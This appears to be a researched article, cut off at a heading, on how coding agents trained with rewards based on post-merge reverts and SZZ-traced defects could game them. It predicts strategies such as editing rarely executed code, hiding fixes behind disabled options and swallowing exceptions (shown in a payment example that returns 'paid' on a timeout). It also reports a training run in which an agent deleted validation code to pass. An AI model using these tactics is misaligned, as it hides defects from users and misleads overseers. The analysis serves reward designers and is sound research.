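# How coding agents could game rewards based on reverts and attributed defects

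## How reverts and attributed defects become a reward

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a project's source code and its history), edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little supervision. Companies train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, its learned tendency to choose one action over another, to favor the actions it took in high-scoring attempts.

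Most rewards for coding agents come from automated tests, which run as soon as the agent has finished. A developer could instead wait until a project has accepted a change, then lower the reward if someone reverts the change or traces a bug to it. This penalty would miss any bug that nobody finds and traces. An agent could therefore raise its reward by writing fewer bugs, but also by making its bugs harder to find or trace, making its changes harder to revert, or turning down difficult work.

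### The life of a change

Suppose the maintainers of an online shop ask an agent to add discount codes to the checkout. The agent reads the relevant files, edits about forty lines, runs the tests and saves its work as a commit, which records the changed lines with an author, a date and a message. It then opens a pull request, asking the maintainers to add the commit to the project's main code. Reviewers may read it closely or hardly at all. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests get no recorded human review. If the maintainers accept the request, the change is merged, and customers get it in the next release.

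Three weeks later a customer enters the same discount code twice, sees a negative total and files a bug report. The maintainers can revert the change by adding a new commit that undoes it, which removes both the bug and the discount code feature. Or they can fix forward, repairing the faulty lines with a new change and keeping the feature.

A reward based on reverts and defects needs an observation window, the period after merge in which a revert or defect still counts against the change. Researchers who measure agent code have used windows of one to three months. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used 30 days to follow merged pull requests from five commercial agents in popular open-source projects. Of the 4,505 requests with a complete window, 22.9% had a candidate fix, meaning a later pull request, tagged as a fix, that edited at least one of the same files. Human annotators and a language-model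 judge then checked whether each candidate repaired the original change, and 4.5% of the merged requests had a fix verified this way. An automatic penalty for every candidate fix would have applied to about five times as many changes as a penalty for verified fixes.

Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so a short window catches many of the bugs that surface early. A 30-day study does not show how many surface later. In 69.6% of the verified cases, the agent that wrote the faulty change also wrote the fix, so tracing the defect back from the fix starts from lines that the agent chose to edit.

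*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted pull requests reverted within 90 days. Maintainers reverted 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Cognition's Devin. Three other agents did not differ reliably from humans. The study treated a pull request as reverted if a commit with a revert-style message touched the file that the pull request changed most. This method misses cases where a maintainer rewrites the code without calling it a revert, and it may include commits that undid someone else's work in the same file.

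These figures leave it unclear whether agents write worse code than people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for merged agent pull requests as for human ones in the same repositories, while Kraishan found one agent with a revert rate well below that of humans and another with a rate above it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes such disagreements to choices of measurement, such as whether a study follows lines or whole pull requests, and whether it counts any modification or only fixes. In training, the same choices would change which behaviour earns a high score.

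### Tracing a bug to its source with SZZ

A revert usually identifies its target, because the standard revert command in git, the most common version-control system, writes the identifier of the undone commit into the message. A fix forward carries no such pointer. Someone has to work out which earlier change introduced the bug, and the standard algorithm for that is SZZ, named after the three people who proposed it. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, set out the procedure:

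1. Take a bug report that the project has marked as fixed.
2. Find the commit that fixed it, typically by looking for the bug's number in the commit message.
3. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted, and look up which earlier commit last touched each of them.
4. Discard commits that came too late to have caused the reported failure.

Their own example has three lines. A fix for bug 42233 changes lines 20 and 40 of a file and deletes line 60. The version-control system shows who last touched each line before the fix:

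| Line | Content | Last changed in | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | `return i/0;` | revision 1.11 | 12 February 2003 |
| 40 | `return 42;` | revision 1.14 | 23 May 2003 |
| 60 | `int i=0;` | revision 1.16 | 10 June 2003 |

All three revisions are candidates, but the bug was reported on 3 April 2003, before revisions 1.14 and 1.16 existed, so neither can have caused the reported failure. The remaining candidate is revision 1.11, whose line does contain a division by zero. The original algorithm keeps a commit made after the bug report as a candidate if it was itself an incomplete attempt at the fix or if another bug's fix also points to it. *SZZ Unleashed* (2019), an open implementation for git, applies the same exceptions.

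In git, the lookup in step 3 uses a command called blame, and its result depends on which lines the fix touches. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) describes variants that skip comments, blank lines or refactorings (edits that reorganise code without changing what it does). When several candidate commits remain, one variant picks the largest and another picks the latest. In a training system, that choice would decide whose reward falls. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a careful variant can blame the wrong commit, or none, when the bug arose in code that the fix didn't touch.

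Step 2 also loses cases, because a bug that nobody links to a commit can't count against the commit that caused it. In two large projects, Śliwerski and colleagues could link only 47% of fixed bugs (the Eclipse programming environment) and 55% (Mozilla) to any change. The data are two decades old, and projects today often enforce such links.

### The reference reward

With a merge, a revert and a traced bug defined, the score takes one line:

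R = M − c_r × V − c_d × N

M is 1 if the change merges and 0 if it does not. V is 1 if maintainers revert the change within the observation window T, and otherwise 0. N is the number of attributed defects within T, where an attributed defect is a bug that people have found, fixed and traced to this change. The designer chooses c_r and c_d, the prices of a revert and of an attributed defect. With c_r = 1 and c_d = 0.5, values picked only for illustration, the discount-code change could earn the following:

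| What happens to the change | R |
|---|---|
| Reviewers reject the pull request | 0 |
| It merges and nobody finds a fault within T | 1 |
| It merges, a bug appears within T, and the fix traces back to it | 0.5 |
| It merges and maintainers revert it within T | 0 |
| It merges and the bug appears after T | 1 |
| It merges, a bug appears within T, and SZZ blames another commit | 1 |

Three of these histories earn the full reward, and in two of them the customer still saw a negative total. The table penalizes a revert once. If a designer also ran SZZ on the revert, it would trace every line the revert removes to the reverted change, and the designer would have to decide whether to penalize the agent twice.

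The average reward matters more to training than any single outcome. If 4.5% of merged changes acquire one attributed defect each, the rate of verified fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?*, then c_d = 0.5 lowers the average reward of a merged change by about 0.02, which is hard to learn from. Raising c_d to 10 makes the average penalty 0.45, but a single attributed defect then cancels the reward from ten merges.

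Because of its merge term, R would score a rejected pull request as 0 regardless of why it was rejected. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a manual study of 717 agent pull requests, concluded that the outcome of a request is not enough to judge the agent, since requests also fail because of a project's workflow or for unrecorded reasons.

### Why such a signal is attractive

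One argument for R is that tests leave out part of what the user intends. For resolving reported issues, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for code, recommends running the repository's tests as the main reward wherever they exist. It also covers signals that take less compute, such as how closely the agent's patch resembles the human developer's. But a test checks only what its author thought to check. The team behind Alibaba's Qwen language models argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that unit tests take little compute and are fairly hard to fool, but cover only a small part of the user's intent. In tasks built from real pull requests, that intent may depend on offline discussions, the project's habits or its maintainers' expectations, which the written task only partly records.

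Simulation does not fully reproduce real use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its agent model, Composer, mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an undated post on the company's site, that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person who directs the agent. Real users bring requirements that no benchmark contains, and deployed code meets inputs that no tester tried. Reverts and bug reports weeks later record these missed requirements and inputs. Collecting them takes no extra work from the project, because maintainers file reports and write fixes anyway.

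Jackson and colleagues also argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users who are trying to get work done will complain, and the company learns from each complaint where its reward is weak. This argument is sound for faults that users notice while they work. It doesn't cover faults that stay invisible for the whole of T, and code with such faults still gets the full reward under R.

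### What companies use today

Cursor's system is the most detailed public example of training on real use. By its own account, the company deploys a version of its model, Composer, collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from users' sessions, and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, checks the new version for regressions with its own test suites, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so several versions can ship in a day.

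In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time, this training of Composer 1.5 made agent edits persist in the codebase 2.28% more often and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The post does not give the starting levels, the margin of error or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. It reports persistence as a result of the experiment and does not present it as the reward used in training.

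Feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour of an edit, generally before the change could be released to customers and so before they could report a bug. Jackson and colleagues want feedback this quickly so that the data come from the same version of the model that they are updating, since older data make training harder and over-optimisation more likely. With a 30-day window and a new version every five hours, the feedback on a change could arrive 144 versions late.

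Cursor also tracks a measure closer to a post-merge outcome. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes Keep Rate, the share of the agent's proposed code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals of time. Cursor uses it to compare versions of the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools. A low Keep Rate suggests that users had to rework what the agent produced. Heule and Katz do not describe Keep Rate as a training reward. If it were used as one, the agent would be rewarded for code that remains, whether because the code works or because nobody has had reason to look at it.

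The Qwen team takes its signal from what users say. It collected sessions in which the company's senior engineers worked with a coding assistant, and had a language model label each user reply as approving, rejecting or neutral. The model had to quote the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. The dataset holds 125,528 sessions and 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels are neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, because people tend to move on to the next task when the work is right and speak up when it is wrong.

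Some of the rejections are replies such as "no, revert it", which ask the assistant to undo an edit during the session and do not record what happened to merged code. The team then trained a model on the dataset to make responses that users had approved more likely and those they had rejected less likely. This model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software issues, while a model trained on the same sessions without the approval labels solved 54.2%. On the company's internal benchmark, the approval labels raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. Judgements by real users can evidently improve a coding agent, at least when the users are experienced engineers watching it work.

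Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) describes an older system that used an even earlier signal, also from before any merge. The company trained a code-completion model on how developers edit text in their programming environment, and claimed a gain equal to doubling the model's size. No outside group is known to have published a check of that claim.

Searches of preprint archives and the web up to October 2026 found no public account of a model trained on post-merge reverts or on defects traced with SZZ. The closest match, Integrity Studio's white paper *Self-Optimizing Agentic Systems* (2026), proposes scoring agents by how much of their code survives 21 days after merge, minus a penalty for rewritten lines, with quicker stand-in rewards to cover the wait. It is a weak source and describes only a design. Researchers do apply the same measures to existing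 agents. For instance, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares how often agents and humans submit bug-introducing commits. Companies disclose little about their training rewards, so the lack of a public account is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### Specification gaming and the evidence for it

R is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that training uses in place of what people want. Here, counts of merges, reverts and traced bugs stand in for software that works and that people can maintain. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the proxy without achieving what it was meant to measure. The Qwen team argues that training widens the gap between the proxy and what people want, because a model under pressure to score well also learns to exploit cases where a high score doesn't reflect the intended result.

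Coding agents already game other rewards. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), researchers trained an agent to repair failing software builds. When they extended training to 3,000 steps, the agent raised its success rate to 65% by removing the validation code. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer also found ways to escape penalties on tasks it was likely to fail.

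Neither case involved R, so claims about how an agent would game R need a label that shows what supports them:

- *Observed in a coding agent*: someone has documented a language-model coding agent behaving this way, whatever reward it was training on. The deleted validation code belongs here.
- *Observed under a similar reward*: people, organisations or other AI systems have behaved this way when a penalty reached them only if somebody found a fault and traced it to them.
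- *Predicted from the reward's accounting*: the behaviour would raise R, as a bug that surfaces after T does in the table of outcomes, but nobody has documented it. Such a prediction shows that the behaviour would pay. Whether training would discover it is a separate question.

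## Why defects in little-used code go unpunished

The discount-code bug was found within three weeks because customers use the checkout every day. If the agent had instead made a mistake in the shop's tax export, which an accountant runs once a year, the maintainers would probably not have heard about it within a 30-day observation window. The change would then have kept its full reward. R penalizes only defects that people find, and they mostly find defects in code they use.

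### The links between a defect and a penalty

A defect lowers R only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The change contains a defect.
2. The faulty code runs with the inputs or timing that make it fail.
3. Someone notices the failure.
4. Someone reports it and a developer fixes it.
5. The tracing method links the fix to the change.
6. All of this happens within the observation window T.

The chance of a penalty is the chance of the first condition multiplied by the chance of each later one given those before it, so small chances of failure at each step add up. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a defect, and each of the four steps from running the code to tracing the fix succeeds 80% of the time before the window closes. The agent is then penalized for 4.1% of its changes, or about two in five of the defective ones, and keeps the full reward for the rest.

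A fall in any of these chances raises the average of R, but only a fall in the first makes the software better.

Whether a defect shows depends on the code's exposure, which is how often the code runs under conditions that would reveal the defect. *Facing the Facts* (2008) repeats an anecdote about a Hewlett-Packard system with no field defects on record. It looked like an example of "zero defects" until the company discovered that nobody was using it.

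Even code that runs constantly can contain defects that appear only under unusual conditions. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) describes one in the Linux kernel. The kernel counts how many tasks are using an object and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. A bug fix made in August 2006 could raise the count twice for one object and lower it only once, so the kernel never freed the memory. To reproduce the failure, a developer had to run a test script in a loop for about 20 minutes, and nobody fixed the defect until August 2025. With a 30-day window, R would have given the 2006 fix the full reward.

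A failure can also go unnoticed. A counting error like this one leaks memory slowly, and Qu points out that the people running a system may see nothing wrong for months, until the system runs out of memory.

Once people do notice a failure, they often repair it quickly. *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (Ruohonen and Alami, 2024) studied regressions in the Linux kernel, meaning things that used to work and then stopped working. Between 2021 and 2024, developers took less than a month on average to fix the regressions the project tracked. Users notice regressions easily because they remember that the feature worked recently.

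In a race condition, two parts of a program touch the same data in an unlucky order. Qu found that races took an average of 5.1 years to go from introduction to fix, longer than any other type of bug. *SoK* (2026) measured from the first crash instead. It covers 6,946 kernel bugs that an automated tester called syzbot reported and developers fixed, and races were among those that developers closed fast. Both results make sense if a race is hard to trigger but easy to recognise after it has caused a crash. Most of the delay would then come before anyone files a report.

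Tracing a defect to its source can also fail. Kernel developers have a standard tag for naming the change that introduced a bug, but Qu found it in only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix.

### A simple model of discovery

Let λ be the rate at which a defect shows itself, in appearances per day. If the chance is the same every day, the defect stays out of sight for T days with a probability of about (1 − λ)^T, which is close to exp(−λT) when λ is small. The chance that it shows itself within the window is therefore

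1 − exp(−λT)

Reliability engineers have long used a curve of this shape, in the Goel–Okumoto model, to predict how many of a program's faults testers will find by a given date.

Assume for now that the first appearance of a defect leads straight to a report, a fix and a correct trace. If the change merges for a reward of 1, the defect has probability p and the penalty is c, then the average reward is

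1 − c × p × (1 − exp(−λT))

This example compares two edits, using illustrative values of T = 30 days and c = 10. One edit is on a busy path, meaning code that runs all the time, and the other is on a rare path.

| | Busy path | Rare path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect, p | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Rate at which the defect shows itself, λ | 0.1 a day | 0.001 a day |
| Chance that it shows within 30 days | 0.95 | 0.03 |
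| Average penalty | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Average reward | 0.52 | 0.94 |

The rare-path edit is four times as likely to contain a defect, yet it earns almost 80% more reward on average. Even a rare-path edit certain to contain a defect would earn an average of 0.70, more than a busy-path edit with a 95% chance of being defect-free.

R also does little to encourage care in rarely used code. In the model, halving the chance of a defect raises the average reward by 0.24 on the busy path but by only 0.03 on the rare path. If extra checking uses a limited resource, such as time or tokens, it may not be worth doing on the rare path.

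The window opens when the change merges, but in real projects, unlike in the model, most users only receive the code at the next release. If that release ships two weeks after the merge, users have 16 days to find the defect, and the busy-path edit earns 0.60. The Shape of Code's *lifetime of coding mistakes in the linux kernel* (2025) makes a similar point about the kernel, which far fewer people run before a release than after it.

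The same analysis plotted how fast developers fixed mistakes before each of 53 kernel releases. Most fixes came in the first few days, and the rate then fell roughly exponentially. The best-fitting curve combined two exponential terms, which could reflect a mix of mistakes that developers find quickly and mistakes they find slowly.

### Bug reports rise with the number of users

Companies rarely publish how many people use their software, so few researchers have been able to compare usage with bug reports. *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric* (Dey and Mockus, 2020) uses such data from two mobile communication apps made by Avaya, one for Android and one for iOS. For each release, it compares the number of crashes with the number of new users, how often each person used the app and how long each session lasted.

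The number of new users mattered most. On Android, a release with twice as many new users had about twice as many crashes. On iOS, it had about three times as many, though the sample there was very small. How often and how long each person used the app had no direct link to the number of crashes. Dey and Mockus suggest that each new user brings a different phone, operating system and way of using the app, and that some of these combinations make it fail.

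If they are right, λ depends more on how many different people and machines reach a piece of code than on how many times it runs. So a script that one server runs every minute could have less exposure than a settings page that a thousand people each open once. Discovery would also slow down once most users have tried a release, so the later days of a long window would reveal fewer defects than the formula predicts.

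The pattern also appears in open-source software. Dey and Mockus modelled the number of issues that users filed against 520 packages from npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code. The model explained 64% of the variation using code size, complexity and downloads, but only 49% when downloads were left out. In a wider set of 4,430 packages, daily downloads helped predict the number of issues for all but 36. Each of those packages had more than 10,000 downloads a month, so the result does not cover code that hardly anyone uses.

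Poor quality can itself reduce exposure. *Facing the Facts* cites two rules from the software researcher Capers Jones: customers report more defects when a product has more users, and fewer when it contains more defects, because people stop using software that keeps failing. If the discount-code box failed so often that the shop stopped offering codes, its remaining bugs could not appear, and R would include no penalty for them.

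### How long defects stay undiscovered

A dormant defect is one that nobody discovers until several releases after it was introduced. The main evidence on how such defects distort a project's records comes from research on defect prediction, which trains models to predict which parts of a program are faulty so that developers know where to test. The models learn from past releases in which researchers have labelled each class, a unit of Java code, as defective or clean. A class with a defect that nobody has found yet is labelled clean.

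Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, measured how many of these labels are wrong. They used 19 Java projects run by the Apache Software Foundation, with 4,101 defects and 616 releases. They dated each defect from the affected version in its bug report, or with SZZ if the report gave none. They then labelled the releases twice, once using only the defects fixed by the end of the training period, which is all a practitioner would know at that point, and once using all defects on record by the end of the project's history.

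In BookKeeper, a storage system, one class looked clean in releases 7 and 8, and it was only after release 11 that the records showed a defect in it. Many other classes followed the same pattern:

| Project | Defective classes, with hindsight | Labelled defective at the time | Still labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajo | 1,261 | 227 | 82% |
| BookKeeper | 836 | 167 | 80% |
| Zeppelin | 786 | 424 | 46% |
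| ZooKeeper | 434 | 308 | 29% |
| Chukwa | 1,031 | 1,010 | 2% |

Across all 19 projects, a median of 46% of defective classes still had a clean label, and in 8 projects more than half did. Falessi and colleagues write that most projects lost more than half, but their column of losses gives the share of defective classes that already had the correct label.

Models trained on the wrong labels found far fewer defects. The researchers trained 15 kinds of model on each set of labels and tested them against the hindsight labels. Recall, the share of truly defective classes that a model flags, was about 90% lower at the median for models trained on the labels available at the time. Precision, the share of flagged classes that are truly defective, did not change significantly. A likely reason is that so much defective code was labelled clean in the training data that the models classified almost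 everything as clean.

Falessi and colleagues then removed from the training data the classes labelled clean in the most recent release, because defects might still be found in them. They kept the classes labelled defective, since later discoveries cannot undo that label. Recall rose by 41% on average and precision by 17%. Extending the removal back three or four releases made precision worse, because the models then had too little data, and most of it was old. R does the opposite with recent evidence and gives a change the full reward as soon as 30 days pass without a traced bug.

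Qu collected 125,183 Linux kernel bugs, going back to 2005, whose fixes name the commit that introduced them, and measured the time from that commit to the fix. The mean was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57% of these bugs within a year, but 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. A reward that counted only bugs fixed within 30 or even 90 days would have missed at least half of them.

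Bug lifetimes also varied by part of the kernel. Bugs lasted an average of 4.2 years in drivers for the CAN bus, a network used in vehicles, and 4.0 years in SCTP, a little-used network protocol, compared with 1.4 years in graphics code. Qu suggests that CAN and SCTP get less testing because they serve a niche, while automated testers work intensively on graphics code. This fits the idea that more use and testing reveal bugs sooner, but doesn't prove it, since old network code may be harder to debug for other reasons.

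Qu's figures come from a venture fund's blog and have not been peer-reviewed. They leave out fixes without a tag and bugs not yet found. Qu sorted the bugs by type and subsystem using simple keyword and file-path rules.

Taken at face value, these figures also show that a single value of λ cannot describe all bugs. If every kernel bug had the same λ, a median lifetime of 0.7 years would imply a mean of 1.0 years, and fewer than 1% of bugs would last more than five years. The actual mean was twice as long, and the share of bugs lasting more than five years was almost twenty times as high. So some defects must have a far lower λ than others, and an agent that benefits from a low λ has a wide range to choose from.

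Faults in bug fixes can take months to show. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) measured how long kernel developers took to discover that a security fix was incomplete. Most discoveries came 50 to 200 days after the original fix. One spelling mistake in a fix leaked uninitialised data and went unnoticed for 1,564 days. An agent that specialised in quick partial fixes would collect most of its rewards before anyone found the gaps.

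### Defects that nobody reports

The model assumed that the first appearance of a defect leads to a report. In *Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery*, Miranskyy, Davison and Reesor (2011) studied four releases of a large business software product and list several kinds of problem that customers do not report. These include minor defects with an obvious workaround, and failures that customers cannot reproduce because several events coincided and a restart cleared the problem. The researchers did not measure how many defects went unreported for these reasons. They note that for the support teams "a bug that is not reported does not exist", and R does not count such a bug either.

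If each appearance of a defect has some chance of being reported, under-reporting has the same effect as a lower λ. For example, if only one appearance in 100 leads to a report, a busy-path defect with λ = 0.1 produces reports at a rate of 0.001 a day, the same as the rare-path defect in the example. But if users would never report a certain defect, however often they met it, it would go unpunished at any λ and with any length of window. If a fifth of all defects were like this, at least a fifth of all defects would go unpunished.

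It is hard to measure how often users report the bugs they see. Dey and Mockus estimate that for about 75% of the 4,430 npm packages, fewer than 1 in 100 regular users ever file an issue. This shows that maintainers of most of these packages hear from only a tiny fraction of their users. It is not the reporting rate, because many of those users may never have met a bug and some downloads are automated.

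Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use the reports a team receives to calculate an upper estimate of the chance that the next user meets a defect nobody has seen. They divide the number of defects that appear in exactly one report by the total number of reports. If testers send in 200 reports and 6 defects appear only once, the estimate is 3%. The reasoning is that when many defects have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all.

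The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value in just 53% of samples. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, because real bug archives usually record that someone filed a defect but not how many people ran into it.

Their work also contains the best argument for R. They observe that ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. If hardly anyone encounters the menu defects, perhaps the agent should receive only a small penalty for them.

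If developers learn of a defect the first time it appears, as the discovery model assumes, then every defect causes one failure before its repair, and a rare defect causes it later. After 30 days, R penalizes the rare-path edit in the example about an eighth as much as the busy-path edit, although over five years the rare-path edit would cause more than three times as many failures (0.17 on average, compared with 0.05). Some late failures are also severe. The oldest bug in Qu's data, at 20.7 years, was a buffer overflow, which attackers look for and trigger on purpose.

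The argument is partly right, however. If the shop removes the tax export after six months, most of its defects will never have hurt anyone, and a low penalty would have been appropriate. R does not distinguish that case from one where a defect will appear later.

### When a measurement error becomes an incentive

Exposure bias is the error of treating code as sound when nobody has had much chance to find its defects. Researchers who study finished projects know about it and can often correct for it. Dey and Mockus divide the number of crashes by the number of users. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method that can include faults that outlast the study period, for which only a minimum age is known. Including them avoids underestimating how long faults last.

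Exposure bias can be fairly harmless for a passive observer. Dey and Mockus argue that usage and internal quality should be independent in released commercial software, since most users have no part in developing it. If so, an analyst who ignores usage will judge some releases too kindly and others too harshly, but more or less at random, so the errors won't favour any particular way of working.

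An agent in training violates this assumption, because its own choices affect how often people run its code. If edits on rare paths earn 0.94 on average and edits on busy paths earn 0.52, training will favour the choices that lead to rare paths. The error then stops averaging out, since the policy moves towards the code where the error is largest. More merged changes would not help, because they would make the gap between the two averages clearer and easier to learn.

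An edit with a 5% chance of a defect earns 0.52 on the busy path. It would earn 1 if the agent removed all risk of a defect, and 0.985 if the agent moved it to the rare path without improving it. Moving the edit therefore brings 97% of the benefit of making it perfect, and it may take much less work.

Dey and Mockus raise a similar concern about human developers, warning that a company that ignores usage when it measures performance could "reward developers of low-usage products". They did not test whether developers respond by seeking out such products.

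Reinforcement learning depends on telling better attempts from worse ones, which a biased measure can do badly. Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi (2020), in *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data*, used the same Apache data to test whether the labels available at the time would identify the best defect prediction model. Those labels identified the true best model in only 49 of 108 comparisons, which covered 18 projects and six measures of accuracy. For Zeppelin, the biased ranking was close to the reverse of the true one on several measures. The models being ranked were fixed, but a policy in training could adapt to the bias.

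Researchers have repeatedly observed exposure bias in software written by people. The claim that an agent would exploit it under R is so far only a prediction, based on how R is calculated. The size of the effect would depend on how freely the agent can choose which code to change. An agent asked to add discount codes has to change the checkout, which is heavily used, but it still decides where to put much of the new logic. An agent that picks its own tasks from a backlog has far more freedom to avoid heavily used code.

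### Why a longer window does not close the gap

The obvious response is to wait longer before giving the reward. The table below repeats the example with different windows and adds a third edit, to a code path that very rarely runs, with the same 20% chance of a defect but λ = 0.0001.

| Window T | Busy path | Rare path | Very rare path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 90 days | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
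| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 5 years | 0.50 | −0.68 | 0.67 |
| No limit | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A longer window helps. At about 288 days, the busy-path edit and the rare-path edit earn the same reward, and with longer windows the safer busy-path edit earns more. But the agent can respond by choosing code that people use even less. With a one-year window, an edit to the very rare path still earns 0.93, and even with a five-year window it earns more than the busy-path edit. For any finite window, some code runs so seldom that its defects probably won't surface before the window closes.

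Records of real projects suggest that such code is common. Falessi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which defects took about a year on average to be found, and conclude that the records of any release less than a year old will miss most of its defects. In Qu's kernel data, which include only bugs that someone eventually found and traced, a one-year window would have missed 43% of the bugs.

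Waiting also makes the reward less useful for training. Cursor updates Composer so often that a one-year window would deliver the final reward about 1,750 versions late. By then Cursor might have replaced the model, and the maintainers might have rewritten the code several times, which would make it harder to trace a bug to the original change.

And however long the window, it does nothing about the defects that users work around or clear with a restart and never report.

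## Editing rarely executed code and making failures quiet

An agent chooses where in a project to make its edit, which affects how often the edited code runs. It also chooses what the code does when something goes wrong, which affects whether anyone notices. Either choice can lower λ, the rate at which a defect becomes apparent, without removing the defect.

### One payment bug, three changes

Suppose the online shop has a bug in its payment retries. When the payment provider does not answer in time, the checkout sends the charge again. Sometimes the provider has already taken the money and only its reply was lost, so the customer pays twice. The shop takes 200 orders a day and one in 1,000 times out, so there are six timeouts in 30 days, three of which lead to a double charge. The maintainers ask the agent to stop the double charges.

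The agent could change the live path, the code that handles every payment. It would give each order an identifier and send it with every payment attempt, so that the provider can recognise and ignore a repeated charge. This would fix the bug, but a mistake would affect ordinary orders. For example, if the agent built the identifier from the customer's name and the date, a second purchase on the same day would fail, and customers would soon complain.

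The agent could instead keep the old code and add the new retry code behind an option that is off by default. Until someone turns the option on, the old code keeps running and three customers a month keep paying twice.

Or the agent could catch the exception. An exception is the signal a program raises when an operation fails, and unless some code catches it, the operation stops with an error. Here the agent drops the retry, catches the timeout and returns a success:

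```python
def pay(order):
    try:
        provider.charge(order.card, order.total)
    except Timeout:
        log.warning("payment timed out")
    return "paid"
```

Nobody pays twice any more, but in three of the six timeouts the provider never took the money, so those customers get their goods for free. They have little reason to complain, and the shop may not find out until it compares its orders with its bank statements. Programmers call hiding an error in this way "swallowing an exception".

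The table uses a 30-day window and a penalty of 10, as before. The live-path fix uses the earlier figures for a busy path, and the disabled option uses those for a very rare path. The caught exception is certain to contain a defect. It produces 0.1 unpaid orders a day. Assuming one in 100 of them leads to a report, a fix and a correct trace, λ is 0.001.

| Change | What happens in 30 days | Chance of a defect | λ per day | Average reward |
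|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-path fix | Everyone pays once, unless the fix is faulty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Disabled option | Three customers still pay twice | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Caught exception | Three orders ship unpaid | 1 | 0.001 | 0.70 |

The live-path fix is the only change that solves the problem, but it receives the lowest reward. R has no penalty for leaving the old bug in place. If a customer reports a double charge and a developer repairs the old retry code, SZZ attributes the bug to whoever wrote that code.

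The ranking depends on what the maintainers do. If they turn the option on within the window, the new code runs often and its defects start to show. If they record the switch as a bug fix, SZZ would trace the changed setting to the agent's commit, which could count against the agent. Reviewers could also reject the weaker changes, for a reward of 0. But if they always accept the live-path fix, the caught exception still earns more on average unless they reject at least a quarter of such changes. The disabled option earns more than the live-path fix unless they reject almost half.

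These rewards are predictions from the reward's accounting.

### Where the edit goes

Several kinds of code run rarely or for few users. An error handler runs only when something fails. Code for an unusual configuration, such as a currency that few customers use, runs only for those customers. Code behind a disabled option does not run until someone enables the option. An agent can also leave a live function in place and add a parallel one, which runs only for callers that someone switches to it.

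Error handlers are the best measured of these. In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora and Fraser (2026) ran the test suites of 25 Python systems with a tool that recorded every method call and any exception raised during it. The tests executed 5,372 methods, and 1,150 of them raised an exception at least once. Half of those did so in at most 10% of their calls, and a quarter in at most 1%. One method in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was called 1,279,848 times and raised an exception once.

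Methods that raised exceptions were also called more often than other methods, with a median of 105 calls against 24. A method can therefore be called often while its exception handler hardly ever runs. An analyst who measured exposure by counting calls to the payment function would treat the timeout handler as frequently run code, although it runs six times a month.

Some exception handlers run often, though. In 136 of the methods, at least 90% of calls raised an exception. One method in Flask, a web framework, checks whether a file path lies inside a folder by attempting an operation that fails when the path is outside it, and 441 of its 448 calls raised an exception. An agent that simply preferred to edit handlers would therefore sometimes edit heavily used code.

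The study's data come from tests, and real users may trigger exceptions more or less often than testers do. The study also excludes methods in which no test raised an exception, so it has no data on handlers that never ran.

Coding agents write many exception handlers that no test reaches. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) ran the test suites of 44 projects, including any tests the agents wrote, on merged pull requests from five coding agents. In Python, the tests did not execute 81.0% of the lines that agents added in exception handlers, compared with 63.1% of lines that assign a value to a variable. In Java the figures were 86.0% and 16.1%, though the Java sample contained only 43 exception-handling lines.

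This pattern was observed in coding agents, but it does not show that they chose these places to avoid discovery. The researchers did not compare the agents with human developers or measure how often the code ran after release. Much of the agents' ordinary Python code also went untested. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the project's existing tests executed none of the changed lines.

### How the code fails

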